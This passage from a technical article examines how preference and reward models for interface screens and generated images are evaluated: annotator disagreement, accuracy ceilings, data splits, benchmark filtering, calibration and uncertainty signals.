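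To find out why designers disagreed, the researchers picked 106 pairs on which they had split 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen of the designers returned to explain their choices, and GPT-5 sorted the 1,378 explanations into themes. Some designers wanted a short, calm list of options, while others wanted everything in view. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more premium. On a Bible app screen, half preferred decorative imagery and half preferred a plainer, more functional layout. On camera screens, some wanted a single obvious capture button and others wanted more modes and controls.

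The designers wrote these explanations afterwards, while looking at their earlier choices, and people do not always report accurately why they chose something. Still, the explanations seem to reflect stable differences in taste more than carelessness.

### Easier and harder pairs

The agreement rate also depends on which pairs people see, as the Apple study by Wu and colleagues shows. Designers gave feedback on generated pages in four ways, and the team turned each kind into pairs of screens, with one marked as preferred. Six researchers from the team, all experts in human–computer interaction, then made 695 choices without knowing which screen the designer had favoured.

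| Designer's feedback | The two screens in the pair | Researchers agreed with designer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Two generated pages | 49.2% |
| Comments | The original, and a language model's rewrite following the comments | 57.3% |
| Sketches | The original, and a rewrite following comments attached to marked areas | 63.6% |
| Revisions | The original, and the designer's own edited version | 76.1% |
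| All four | | 61.7% |

On ranked pairs, the researchers agreed with the designers about as often as they would have by chance. One reason is that the designers never saw the worst pages, because the team kept only the eight that the UIClip model scored highest out of 32 generated for each description. Suppose 30% of unfiltered pairs include a page with overlapping text, and people agree on 95% of those pairs but only 55% of the others. Overall agreement is then 67%. If a filter removes the pages with overlapping text, agreement drops to 55%, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

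Wu and colleagues give this explanation, but they didn't collect choices on unfiltered pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. They compare their result with *UIClip* (2024), in which 12 designers judged the same ten pairs with an alpha of 0.37, but ten pairs are too few for a precise comparison. The Apple figures are also imprecise. The four rates average 61.6%, close to the overall 61.7%, so each is probably based on about 170 choices and has a margin of error of roughly seven points. The true rate for ranked pairs could be in the mid-fifties, about the same as for DesignPref's login screens, and the difference between comments and sketches could be chance.

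Revision pairs are easier to compare because both screens show the same page. The designer changed what looked wrong and left the rest alone, so the researcher only has to judge whether the changes helped. With two separately generated pages, one might have the better layout and the other the better colours, so the researcher has to decide which matters more. Wu and colleagues interpret the 76.1% as a sign of less noise in the labels. That is partly right, but the revision pairs are also simpler to judge, and a model that learns to judge them may still struggle to choose between two unrelated layouts.

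Comparisons are also easier when one version has been deliberately made worse. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, a coding agent inserted usability defects into websites, and three of the paper's authors inspected a sample without knowing which sites had them. For 75% of the sites, all three judged the defective version less usable. If they had guessed at random, this would have happened 12.5% of the time.

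In image datasets, people also agree less when the generators are of similar quality. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset HPDv2. For its test set, ten annotators ranked images from nine generators and some real photographs. Agreement was 93.1% for comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65.2% for those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, 1.4. Across all combinations, it ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% and averaged about 78%. A high agreement rate may therefore only mean that a dataset pairs strong generators with weak ones.

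### Training only on pairs that people agree about

Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, and 59.9% for HPDv2, and take the difference as evidence that HPDv3 is better annotated. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators but give no formula. It can't be the agreement rate reported in the HPDv2 paper, because that rate was at least 61.6% for every combination of generators. Neither figure can therefore be used in the agreement formula above.

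Annotators may also have agreed more often for reasons other than careful work. To join, they had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test questions. This test screens out careless people, but also people whose taste differs from the artists'. HPDv3 also adds carefully selected photographs, which may create more pairs with an obvious winner.

Ma and colleagues also don't define the 95% annotator confidence they required for training pairs. In one of their examples, eight of nine votes give a confidence of 0.98, so confidence isn't simply the share of votes. Whatever the exact rule, annotators were close to unanimous on the pairs that were kept. A simplified rule, which keeps a pair if at least nine of ten annotators agree, shows roughly what such a filter removes.

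| How people in general split on the pair | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 90–10 | 74% |
| 70–30 | 15% |
| 50–50 | 2% |

The filter removes most of the pairs on which taste differs. Some 70–30 pairs pass by chance, and in the training data they look the same as pairs with 90–10 agreement or higher. This does little harm to ranking, since a contested pair has no clear order to learn, but it is worse for anyone who needs calibrated probabilities. Nearly every remaining pair pushes the model towards a large score gap, and very few reflect a 60–40 split. The training choices therefore do little to stop the model from giving 0.95 to an image that only 60% of people prefer.

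HPSv3 was trained on some contested pairs, because only 652,000 of its 1.52 million training pairs came through this filter. Another 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by users of a web application, and 150,000 were choices by Midjourney users. A further 250,000 came from HPDv2, but a separate model had selected those.

### Whether people know when they are unsure

An even split can arise in two ways. Of twenty designers, ten may firmly prefer the light theme and ten the dark one, or all twenty may have no real preference and pick almost at random. Both give an agreement rate of about 50%, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting votes, but they might by asking people how sure they are.

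*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eye movements can predict which image people prefer and how confident they are. Thirty people each chose one image from each of 60 pairs of generated photorealistic images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. After each choice, they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On average, each person reported high confidence in 28 of the 60 choices and low confidence in about 10.

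The researchers then tried to predict whether a choice was highly confident, testing the model on people whose data had not been used to fit it. The best single predictor was how often the eyes switched between the two images, which gave 66.1% accuracy. Response time gave 58.1%, and always answering "not highly confident" would give 55.0%. People took longer over low-confidence choices and also switched more often per second, 0.38 times compared with 0.31 in high-confidence ones.

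Gaze is a real but modest signal of confidence, and it barely beats response time on a measure that doesn't depend on where one draws the line between confident and unsure. The probability of ranking a random confident choice above a random unsure one was 0.70 with gaze and 0.66 with response time, which a website can record without an eye tracker. Both signals were used to predict how confident people said they were, which may not match how reliable their choices were. The study didn't repeat pairs to see whether low-confidence choices changed. At least ten people saw each pair, but the paper doesn't report whether people disagreed more on the pairs they were unsure about.

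Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving uncertain choices less weight in training, sending them for review or filtering them out. Filtering would have the same drawback as in HPDv3, because the model would train on fewer pairs that people find hard.

### The highest possible accuracy on one person's vote

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict the choice of a person it has no information about. Even a model given the exact split of opinion on every pair can do no better than predict the majority's choice, which is right with probability m, the majority's share. Two people agree on that pair with probability m² + (1 − m)². DesignPref's average agreement of 0.624 therefore limits the average of m but doesn't determine it.

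At one extreme, all pairs are equally contested. Then every pair has an agreement rate of 0.624, and solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.624 - 1}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.498}{2} = 0.749$$

At the other extreme, a share u of the pairs is unanimous and people split evenly on the rest. The agreement rate is then

$$u + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u) = 0.624, \quad \text{so } u = 0.248$$

The model is always right on the unanimous pairs and right half the time on the others, so its accuracy is 0.248 + 0.752 × 0.5 = 0.624.

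For every other mixture of pairs, the best average accuracy is between 62.4% and 74.9%. On any single pair, the best accuracy exceeds the agreement rate by (1 − m)(2m − 1), which is never negative, so the average can't be below 62.4%. The maximum is 74.9% because m rises more slowly as agreement increases, so a mixture of easy and hard pairs has a lower average m than a set of equally contested pairs with the same overall agreement.

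The 106 contested pairs help to narrow the range, assuming they are all the pairs in DesignPref that split 10–10 or 11–9. If every pair had a true split of 75–25, about 24 of the 600 would have come out that close by chance. If a quarter were unanimous and the rest even, about 224 would have. The actual number lies between these, so a smooth spread of opinion fits better, with some pairs nearly even, some nearly unanimous and many in the middle. A symmetric beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, predicts 107 such pairs when it is set to give 62.4% agreement, and it puts the best possible accuracy at 71%. That figure is only an estimate from one convenient curve, but it is more plausible than either extreme.

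The limits also differ by type of screen. People agree 72% of the time on forms, so the best possible accuracy there is between 72% and 83%. On login screens they typically agree 55% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is between 55% and 66%. An accuracy of 65% would be close to the upper limit on login screens but poor on forms.

### Predicting a majority or a known person

The accuracy ceiling is higher when the target is a majority vote rather than a single vote. On a pair with a 75–25 split, the best prediction of one vote is right 75% of the time. It matches the majority of three votes 84% of the time and the majority of nine 95% of the time, because individual deviations tend to cancel out. On an evenly split pair, however, accuracy stays at 50% for any odd number of voters. The same model can therefore score much higher when tested against majorities than against single votes.

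*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a researcher agreed with a single annotator on 65.3% of image pairs and with the annotators' majority on 73.4%. Oddly, individual annotators agreed with their own majority only 53.9% of the time, which the paper doesn't explain. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers rated interfaces from 1 to 5, with alphas between 0.33 for colour and 0.43 for layout. Combining judgments helped here too, since the average of three ratings was more reliable than a single rating.

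If the model knows whose choice it is predicting, disagreement between people no longer limits its accuracy, but each person's inconsistency still does. Ten designers who always choose light themes and ten who always choose dark ones are all perfectly predictable, even though their votes split evenly. If a designer repeated the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, the ceiling for that designer would be between 80% and 89% by the earlier formula. The actual figure can't be calculated from the DesignPref dataset, because each designer judged each pair only once.

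Peng and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the designer by comparing their single-designer models with models fitted to everyone's choices. They measured how well both kinds predicted individual designers' choices on unseen screens.

| Model | Training choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per designer, graded margins | 360 | 60.2% |
| One per designer, single margin | 360 | 57.2% |
| Pooled, graded margins | 7,200 | 57.5% |
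| Pooled, graded margins | 360 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5, no examples | none | 57.7% |

The best personal models beat the pooled model despite being trained on a twentieth of the data. One would expect this if designers have stable tastes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With a single margin, the personal models did no better than the larger pooled model, and the researchers didn't test a pooled model with a single margin. All the test choices concern the same 120 pairs, and the paper gives no error bars. Even if the 2,400 test votes were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point. The larger pooled model also predicted the exact answer on the four-point scale more often, at 41.2% against 34.4%.

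Copying the choice of another designer, picked at random, would be right 62.4% of the time across the dataset, more often than any of these models. Disagreement among designers therefore explains only part of the models' errors. If the ceiling for an unknown designer is about 71%, even the best possible model would get about 29 choices in 100 wrong, while the larger pooled model got about 43 wrong.

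## Tests on held-out human choices

To measure held-out accuracy, developers set aside some of the human choices before training, then count how often the finished model scores the chosen candidate above the rejected one in those pairs. Scoring at random would give about 50%. Peng and colleagues divided each designer's 600 choices into 360 for training, 120 for validation and 120 for testing. Developers use validation choices for decisions such as when to stop training. If they used the test choices instead, the reported accuracy would be too high. For example, if twenty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 60% and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 68% on 120 test pairs. A developer who picks that version by its test score will therefore overstate its accuracy by about eight points.

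### What each way of splitting the data tests

Suppose a developer has six pairs of login pages, drawn from four pages, and randomly assigns each pair to training or testing. In the training pairs, people might prefer A to B and B to C, while the pair of A and C is held out for testing. A model that has memorised a high score for A, a middling score for B and a low score for C will get the test pair right without having learned anything that applies to a fifth page.

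Peng and colleagues prevent this by putting all pairs that contain a given screen in the same split. Each screen was compared with the three others made for the same description, so all six pairs for a description stay together. The 120 test pairs therefore come from 20 descriptions that the model never trained on.

The rule also has to apply across designers. If the researchers had assigned individual votes at random, about 12 of the 20 votes on each pair would have landed in the training set. Assuming the smooth spread of opinion fitted to DesignPref earlier, a lookup table that predicted the majority of those votes would get about 69% of the test votes right. That is nine points above the best model in the paper, even though the table can't score a new screen.

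| Split by | What the test measures | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Missing comparisons between known candidates | The candidates' scores, learned from their other pairs |
| Candidate | New outputs, possibly for familiar requests | Near-copies made for the same request |
| Request | New requests, with familiar generators and annotators | Reworded requests, the look of each generator, the annotators' tastes |
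| Annotator | New people | Other people's votes on the same pairs, unless the requests are new too |
| Generator | Outputs of a new generator | Repeated requests, outputs of closely related generators |
| Date | Everything that changes after the training data were collected | Repeated requests, older images that were already in the training data |

The right split depends on how people will use the model. A designer who wants a model of her own taste needs a test on new requests but not on new people. A company that will score pages from next year's code generators needs a split by generator or by date. A split by date comes closest to real use, but if accuracy drops, the developer can't tell whether new requests, new generators or changing tastes caused it.

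Splitting by prompt matters a great deal for image data. Ma and colleagues found that HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic and the ImageReward dataset often link more than 100 images to the same prompt. If a developer split such data by pair, many prompts and images would appear in both the training set and the test set.

Splitting the data by request still leaves images from the same generators in both the training and test sets. In HPDv3, two generators, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, have 400 images each in the test set and none in the training set, but most of the others appear in both. A model can do well partly by recognising which generator made an image. In the near-unanimous comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, for example, a model that can recognise GLIDE's style hardly needs to judge the picture. The paper's main accuracy table gives one figure for the whole HPDv3 test set, so it doesn't show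 whether HPSv3 does worse on the two new generators.

Xu and colleagues took their 466 test requests from annotators who agreed with the researchers more often. This probably removed some careless answers, but it also made the test less representative of people whose taste differs from the researchers'.

### How much an accuracy varies by chance

If a model gets 65% of 120 independent pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is

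$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{120}} = 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%, so the test can't distinguish a mediocre model from a very good one. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,300 independent pairs.

Pairs from the same request aren't independent, though. If a model overrates one of four login pages, it may get three of the six pairs wrong because of that one mistake. The ImageReward test has 6,399 comparisons from 466 requests, or about 14 per request. If they were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points. But suppose that whether the model is right on one pair has a correlation of 0.2 with whether it is right on another pair from the same request. The variance is then larger by a factor of

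$$1 + (13.7 - 1) \times 0.2 = 3.5$$

and the standard error is 1.1 points, as if there were only about 1,800 independent comparisons. At the extreme, where the model gets either all or none of a request's pairs right, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

Developers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole requests. They draw 466 requests at random from the original 466, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the pairs for each drawn request, calculate the accuracy, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Xu and colleagues average the accuracy within each request before averaging across requests, so a request with nine ranked images and 36 pairs counts no more than one with four images and six pairs. The accuracy of each resample should be averaged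 the same way.

To compare two models, developers should score both on the same resampled requests and record the difference for each resample. Some requests are hard for every model, and this difficulty mostly cancels out in the difference. In DesignPref, the personal models' lead of 2.7 points over the larger pooled model comes from only 20 screen descriptions. If the lead varied between descriptions with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error would be 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Adding designers would not fix this, because they would all be judging outputs for the same 20 descriptions.

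### Published accuracies for image models

In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65.14% for ImageReward. On the same test, CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, got 54.8%, and a similar network called BLIP got 57.8%. ImageReward is BLIP with further training on human choices, which added about seven points. Training on 1,000 requests was enough for most of that gain, bringing accuracy to 63.1%. Doubling the number of requests from 4,000 to 8,000 raised it only from 64.7% to 65.1%.

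PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2, trained on HPDv2, followed in the same year. HPSv3 came out in 2025. Each paper used its own selection of test sets. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, evaluating all four models on the same 54,170 pairs from four datasets. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

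| Test set | Models trained on choices from the same dataset | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | ImageReward, HPSv3 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| HPDv2 | HPSv2, HPSv3 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3 | HPSv3 | 58.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 76.0 |
| GenAI-Bench | None | 63.4 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Average of the four sets | | 65.3 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 74.8 |

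On the first three sets, these figures are within about one point of those Ma and colleagues published. HPSv3 has the highest accuracy on every set, but its lead over PickScore shrinks from 10.4 points on HPDv3, where only HPSv3 had trained on choices from the same dataset, to 1.0 point on GenAI-Bench, where neither model had. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of at least 1.1 points. HPSv3 leads by more than five points on the average in the last row, but much of that lead comes from HPDv3.

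PickScore has the same advantage on its own data. Ma and colleagues report that it scores 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, compared with 63.8% for HPSv2. They also trained HPSv3's architecture on one older dataset at a time.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward only | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic only | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
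| HPDv2 only | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| Full mixture with HPDv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Each of the three older datasets gives the best single-dataset result on its own test set. Ma and colleagues take the last row as evidence that HPDv3 provides better supervision. It may, but the mixture in that row also includes the older datasets, and it is the only training set with choices collected in the same way as those in the HPDv3 test. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the result comes from the quality of the new data and how much from its resemblance to the test.

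Another result from Feng and colleagues raises doubts about how much visual detail these tests require. Their model scores images while the internal representation is still 20% image and 80% random noise. One version, trained to reproduce HPSv3's rankings, correctly predicts 70.0% of the choices in HPDv3, compared with 65.7% for PickScore on the clean images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3. Still, it suggests that coarse properties such as layout and colour determine people's choices in many of the pairs, or that they reveal which generator made each image. High accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that a model would notice two slightly misaligned form fields.

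Some papers also report how well a model ranks generators, and these results look much better than its accuracy on individual choices. Xu and colleagues found that average ImageReward scores ranked six generators in the same order as human evaluators did, although the model correctly predicts only about 65% of individual choices. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3's ranking of generators and the human ranking. Averaging over many images cancels out errors on single images, so a model can be reliable for comparing generators but unreliable for choosing between two pages.

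### Models trained on choices and general models as judges

Developers can also skip the training and ask a general model which of two images is better. Published comparisons often list these prompted judges next to models trained on human choices, but they fail in different ways. A trained model depends on the choices it learned from, while a prompted judge depends on its instructions and may change its answer when the images are swapped. It may also pick an image without giving scores, which leaves no score gap for calculating a probability.

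In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both types and built a model that combines them. For each request, the model writes weighted criteria, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each, and picks the image with the higher weighted total. To make its training examples, the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro which image people had preferred and had it write criteria and scores that fit the choice, so the reasons in the examples come from Gemini rather than from the people who chose.

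The table below gives some of their accuracies. GenAI-Bench-Verified is a subset of GenAI-Bench that they relabelled and filtered.

| Judge | How it learned the task | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Human choices | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| PickScore | Human choices | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| HPSv3 | Human choices | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
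| RubricRM, 9B | Human choices, with written criteria | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompt only | 66.3 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt only | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |

Neither type is better overall. HPSv3 scores almost seven points higher than GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench but more than seven points lower on Multimodal RewardBench 2. This may be because Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses newer generators and demanding prompts, so the better image is often the one that follows the request, not simply the one that looks better.

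An experiment with the same base model supports the idea that training on choices helps most on familiar kinds of pair. Kan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to output the preferred image directly, without criteria. Its accuracy rose from about 63% to 71.1% on GenAI-Bench but was essentially unchanged at 66.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. With the written criteria, but before any reinforcement learning, accuracy was higher than before training on both sets, at 73.0% and 70.3% respectively.

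Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The paper lists the untrained Qwen3.5-9B at 70.7% on GenAI-Bench-Verified in one place and 72.5% in another. That 1.8-point difference is larger than the 0.3 points separating RubricRM from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning, with 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each. Humans exceed 90% accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro reaches 75 to 80%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro get between 66% and 75%, and GPT-4o gets 59%. The models seem to have plenty of room for improvement, but human accuracy is high partly because the benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed.

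The average also hides large differences within the benchmark. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), judges score between 47% and 66% on image prompts from the WISE collection, and between 48% and 78.5% on those from RealUnify. Including more WISE prompts would lower every judge's average.

There is much less evidence for interface designs, and both types of model have low accuracy on them. On DesignPref's test choices, the best trained models got 60.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.7% and CLIP got 46.7%. When Peng and colleagues added eight of the same designer's earlier choices to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 56.5% and GPT-5 rose about one point to 58.9%. The accuracies of 75% or 85% on some image sets therefore don't carry over to web pages and app screens.

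### Why scores on different test sets can't be compared

HPSv3 gets 85.4% on HPDv2 and 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The model is the same in both tests, so the 25-point difference comes entirely from the pairs and their labels. Text models also score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench, because the newer benchmark is harder.

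Filtering for agreement can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. To make GenAI-Bench-Verified, Kan and colleagues asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept a pair only if all three agreed with the original label. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A, and the original annotator and the three experts are a random sample of those people. All four choose A with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240 and B with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008. The filter therefore keeps about a quarter of such pairs, and A is the labelled winner in 97% of those it keeps. A model that always picks A is right 70% of the time before filtering and 97% of the time afterwards.

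The filter also removes contested pairs more often than easy ones. If a dataset has equal numbers of pairs that split 90–10, 70–30 and 50–50, the best possible accuracy is 70% before filtering and 93% afterwards. An accuracy of 80% on the filtered set would therefore be unimpressive, even though a model could reach it on the unfiltered set only by luck.

Filtering removes genuine errors too. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and incorrect preference labels in GenAI-Bench. HPSv3's accuracy rises from 70.9% on the original set to 81.0% on the verified one. At least two explanations fit this rise. If the filter removed only wrongly labelled pairs, about 16% of the original labels were wrong. If it removed only pairs on which HPSv3 does no better than chance, it removed about a third of the dataset. It probably removed some of each, but the proportions can't be calculated from the accuracies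 alone.

Subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for a filter, because filtering can raise models' scores by different amounts. UnifiedReward-9B, a trained model, gains only 3.6 points from the filtering, while HPSv2 gains 9.3. UnifiedReward-9B scores slightly higher than HPSv2 on the original set but more than five points lower on the verified one.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score ties. Suppose 200 of 1,000 votes are ties and a model predicts 560 of the other 800 correctly. Its accuracy is 70% if the researchers drop the ties, 66% if they give half a point for each tie, and 56% if they count every tie as an error. Kan and colleagues drop ties and "both bad" votes from GenAI-Bench.

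Two groups published different datasets called GenAI-Bench in 2024. Feng and colleagues cite one, and Kan and colleagues cite the other. The two papers report almost the same accuracy as each other for HPSv3 and for PickScore, which suggests that they used the same pairs, but the citations don't confirm it.

A result is therefore hard to interpret without the date, the test set, the filter, the treatment of ties, the number of separate requests and any training on related data. Papers don't always report all of these. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for HPDv3 and a 95% confidence threshold for training pairs, but don't clearly state which applies to the test pairs.

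### Log loss and calibration error

Accuracy is the same whether a score gap is 0.01 or 10, so it can't show whether a predicted probability is reliable.

Log loss takes the probabilities into account. It is the training loss calculated on held-out choices:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the candidate the person actually chose. Lower is better. A model that always gives 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693, whatever people choose.

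Expected calibration error compares the probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes occur. One sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean probability}_b \rvert$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total number. A model whose predictions of 0.7 come true 70% of the time has no error in that bin.

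Two hypothetical models are both right on 70% of the test pairs. The cautious one always gives its preferred candidate a probability of 0.70, and the overconfident one always gives it 0.99.

| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for its preferred candidate | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Log loss when right | 0.357 | 0.010 |
| Log loss when wrong | 1.204 | 4.605 |
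| Average log loss | 0.611 | 1.389 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |

The overconfident model's log loss is twice that of a coin toss, even though it picks the right candidate much more often. The large penalties for its few confident mistakes outweigh what it gains from being slightly more certain when it is right.

The calibration errors in the table count each pair in both directions. If the model gives A over B a probability of 0.70 and the person chose A, the calculation includes one prediction of 0.70 for an event that happened and one of 0.30 for an event that didn't. Preference datasets often store the chosen candidate first, so if one used only the probability that the first candidate wins, the observed frequency would be 1 in every bin. The cautious model would give 0.70 on the pairs it gets right and 0.30 on the others. Its calibration error would be 0.42 and the overconfident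 model's would be 0.30, which would rank the two models the wrong way round.

Counting each pair in both directions doesn't double the evidence, and small tests produce noisy estimates. With 120 pairs counted this way and spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of six or seven points by chance. Developers should report an interval for this error too, again by resampling whole requests.

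A useless model can also have a low calibration error. One that gives every pair 0.5 has an error of zero when each pair counts in both directions. A less extreme model might give its preferred candidate 0.70 on every pair, but be right 85% of the time on forms and 55% of the time on login screens. If the test has equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the measured calibration error is zero. This model's log loss is 0.611, while a model with the same preferences that gave 0.85 on forms and 0.55 on login screens would have a log loss of 0.555. Unlike calibration error alone, log loss therefore rewards a model for separating contested pairs from clear ones.

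Developers can often improve poor calibration on pairs like those in the test simply by dividing all of the model's score gaps by a number chosen on the validation choices. In the example, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and one of 0.70 to a gap of 0.85, so dividing the overconfident model's gaps by 5.4 would turn it into the cautious model. The order of the scores stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change.

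Ma and colleagues show that the training objectives of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all reduce to logistic loss (log loss) on the score gap. Yet their main comparison of preference models reports accuracy and rank correlations, as do the comparisons by Peng and colleagues. Kan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues report accuracy in theirs. There is therefore good evidence about how often these models pick the preferred image, but little about whether a probability of 0.9 from HPSv3 means that nine people in ten would agree.

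Testing calibration on filtered pairs wouldn't settle this. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer A, but A wins in 97% of the pairs that pass the filter. A model that gives A a probability of 0.97 would look calibrated on those pairs but would be overconfident about ordinary users. A developer who wants to predict how people split needs test pairs that weren't filtered for agreement, preferably with several votes on each.

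### Calibration on unfamiliar pairs

Log loss and calibration error are averages over the test pairs, so they depend on which kinds of pair the test includes. Suppose a model gives its preferred page a probability of 0.95 in 200 of 1,000 test pairs. Of these, 190 compare left-to-right pages, and the model is right on 95% of them. The other ten compare Arabic pages, and it is right on only two. Across all 200 pairs it is right about 91% of the time, so the ten Arabic pairs add less than one point to the calibration error of the whole test, and a test with no Arabic pairs would not reveal the model's overconfidence on them.

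Rescaling the gaps wouldn't help either. With a divisor that gives the right probabilities for left-to-right pages, the model would still score the wrong Arabic page higher, and its confidence could stay high. Measuring calibration on Arabic pages requires collecting choices between Arabic pages. A developer who knows in advance that users will request Arabic pages can collect those choices, but no held-out set can include every kind of design that users will eventually ask for.

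## Experiments comparing ways to measure uncertainty

Users will ask for designs that nobody has voted on, so an uncertainty signal has to work on a new pair of outputs without any votes. Developers can choose from several signals, ranging from the size of the gap between the two outputs' scores to the disagreement among many copies of a model, and the same simple test applies to all of them.

### Keeping some predictions and flagging the rest

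Suppose a model predicts 700 of 1,000 held-out choices correctly. The developer ranks the predictions by an uncertainty signal, keeps the 600 that look most certain and flags the other 400.

| | Kept (600 pairs) | Flagged (400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a useful signal | 480 (80%) | 220 (55%) |
| Right, with a useless signal | 420 (70%) | 280 (70%) |

A useless signal flags pairs at random, so accuracy is the same on flagged and unflagged pairs. With the useful signal, accuracy differs by 25 points between the two groups. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. On a test of 120 pairs, the standard error would be nearly 9 points.

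To compare two signals fairly, the developer should keep the same number of pairs with each, because keeping fewer pairs can usually raise accuracy. Researchers also use the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The useful signal in the table gets 0.64, if ties count as half.

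Passing this test shows that a signal can identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, but not that the model was guessing when it made them. Suppose people split 80–20 on each of 600 pairs and 55–45 on each of the other 400, and the model has learned these splits and always predicts the majority choice. It will get about 480 right in the first group and 220 in the second, as in the table. This model isn't guessing, and more training data wouldn't improve it.

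### What each signal computes, costs and misses

Using the score gap requires no extra model runs, since the model scores both outputs anyway. If the training data cover similar pairs, the pairs with the smallest gaps are the ones people disagree on. But a developer who flags only small gaps will miss confident guesses, such as the gap of 3.5 in favour of the wrong Arabic login page. Any other signal should have to identify guesses better than the gap does to justify the extra computation.

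In an ensemble of small heads, the encoder processes each candidate once, and several heads each compute a score from its output. The measure of uncertainty is how much the gap between two candidates' scores varies across the heads. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 nodes. On an encoder that outputs 4,096 numbers, all 20 heads together would have about 11 million parameters, compared with billions in the encoder. But because the heads share the same encoder output, their spread can't reflect uncertainty about anything the encoder leaves out.

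An adapter is a small trainable addition to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. An adapter of the size that *RewardUQ* uses would add 131,000 parameters to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, less than 1% of its 16.8 million entries. Each member of an adapter ensemble can learn to extract different features from a screenshot, which small heads on a shared encoder can't do, but the large network has to run once for each adapter.

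Dropout sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero at random during training, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally switch it off for predictions. If they leave it on and repeat the prediction, the scores vary, and the spread gives an estimate of the network's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random patterns of zeros just before the final layer, so most of the network needs to run only once.

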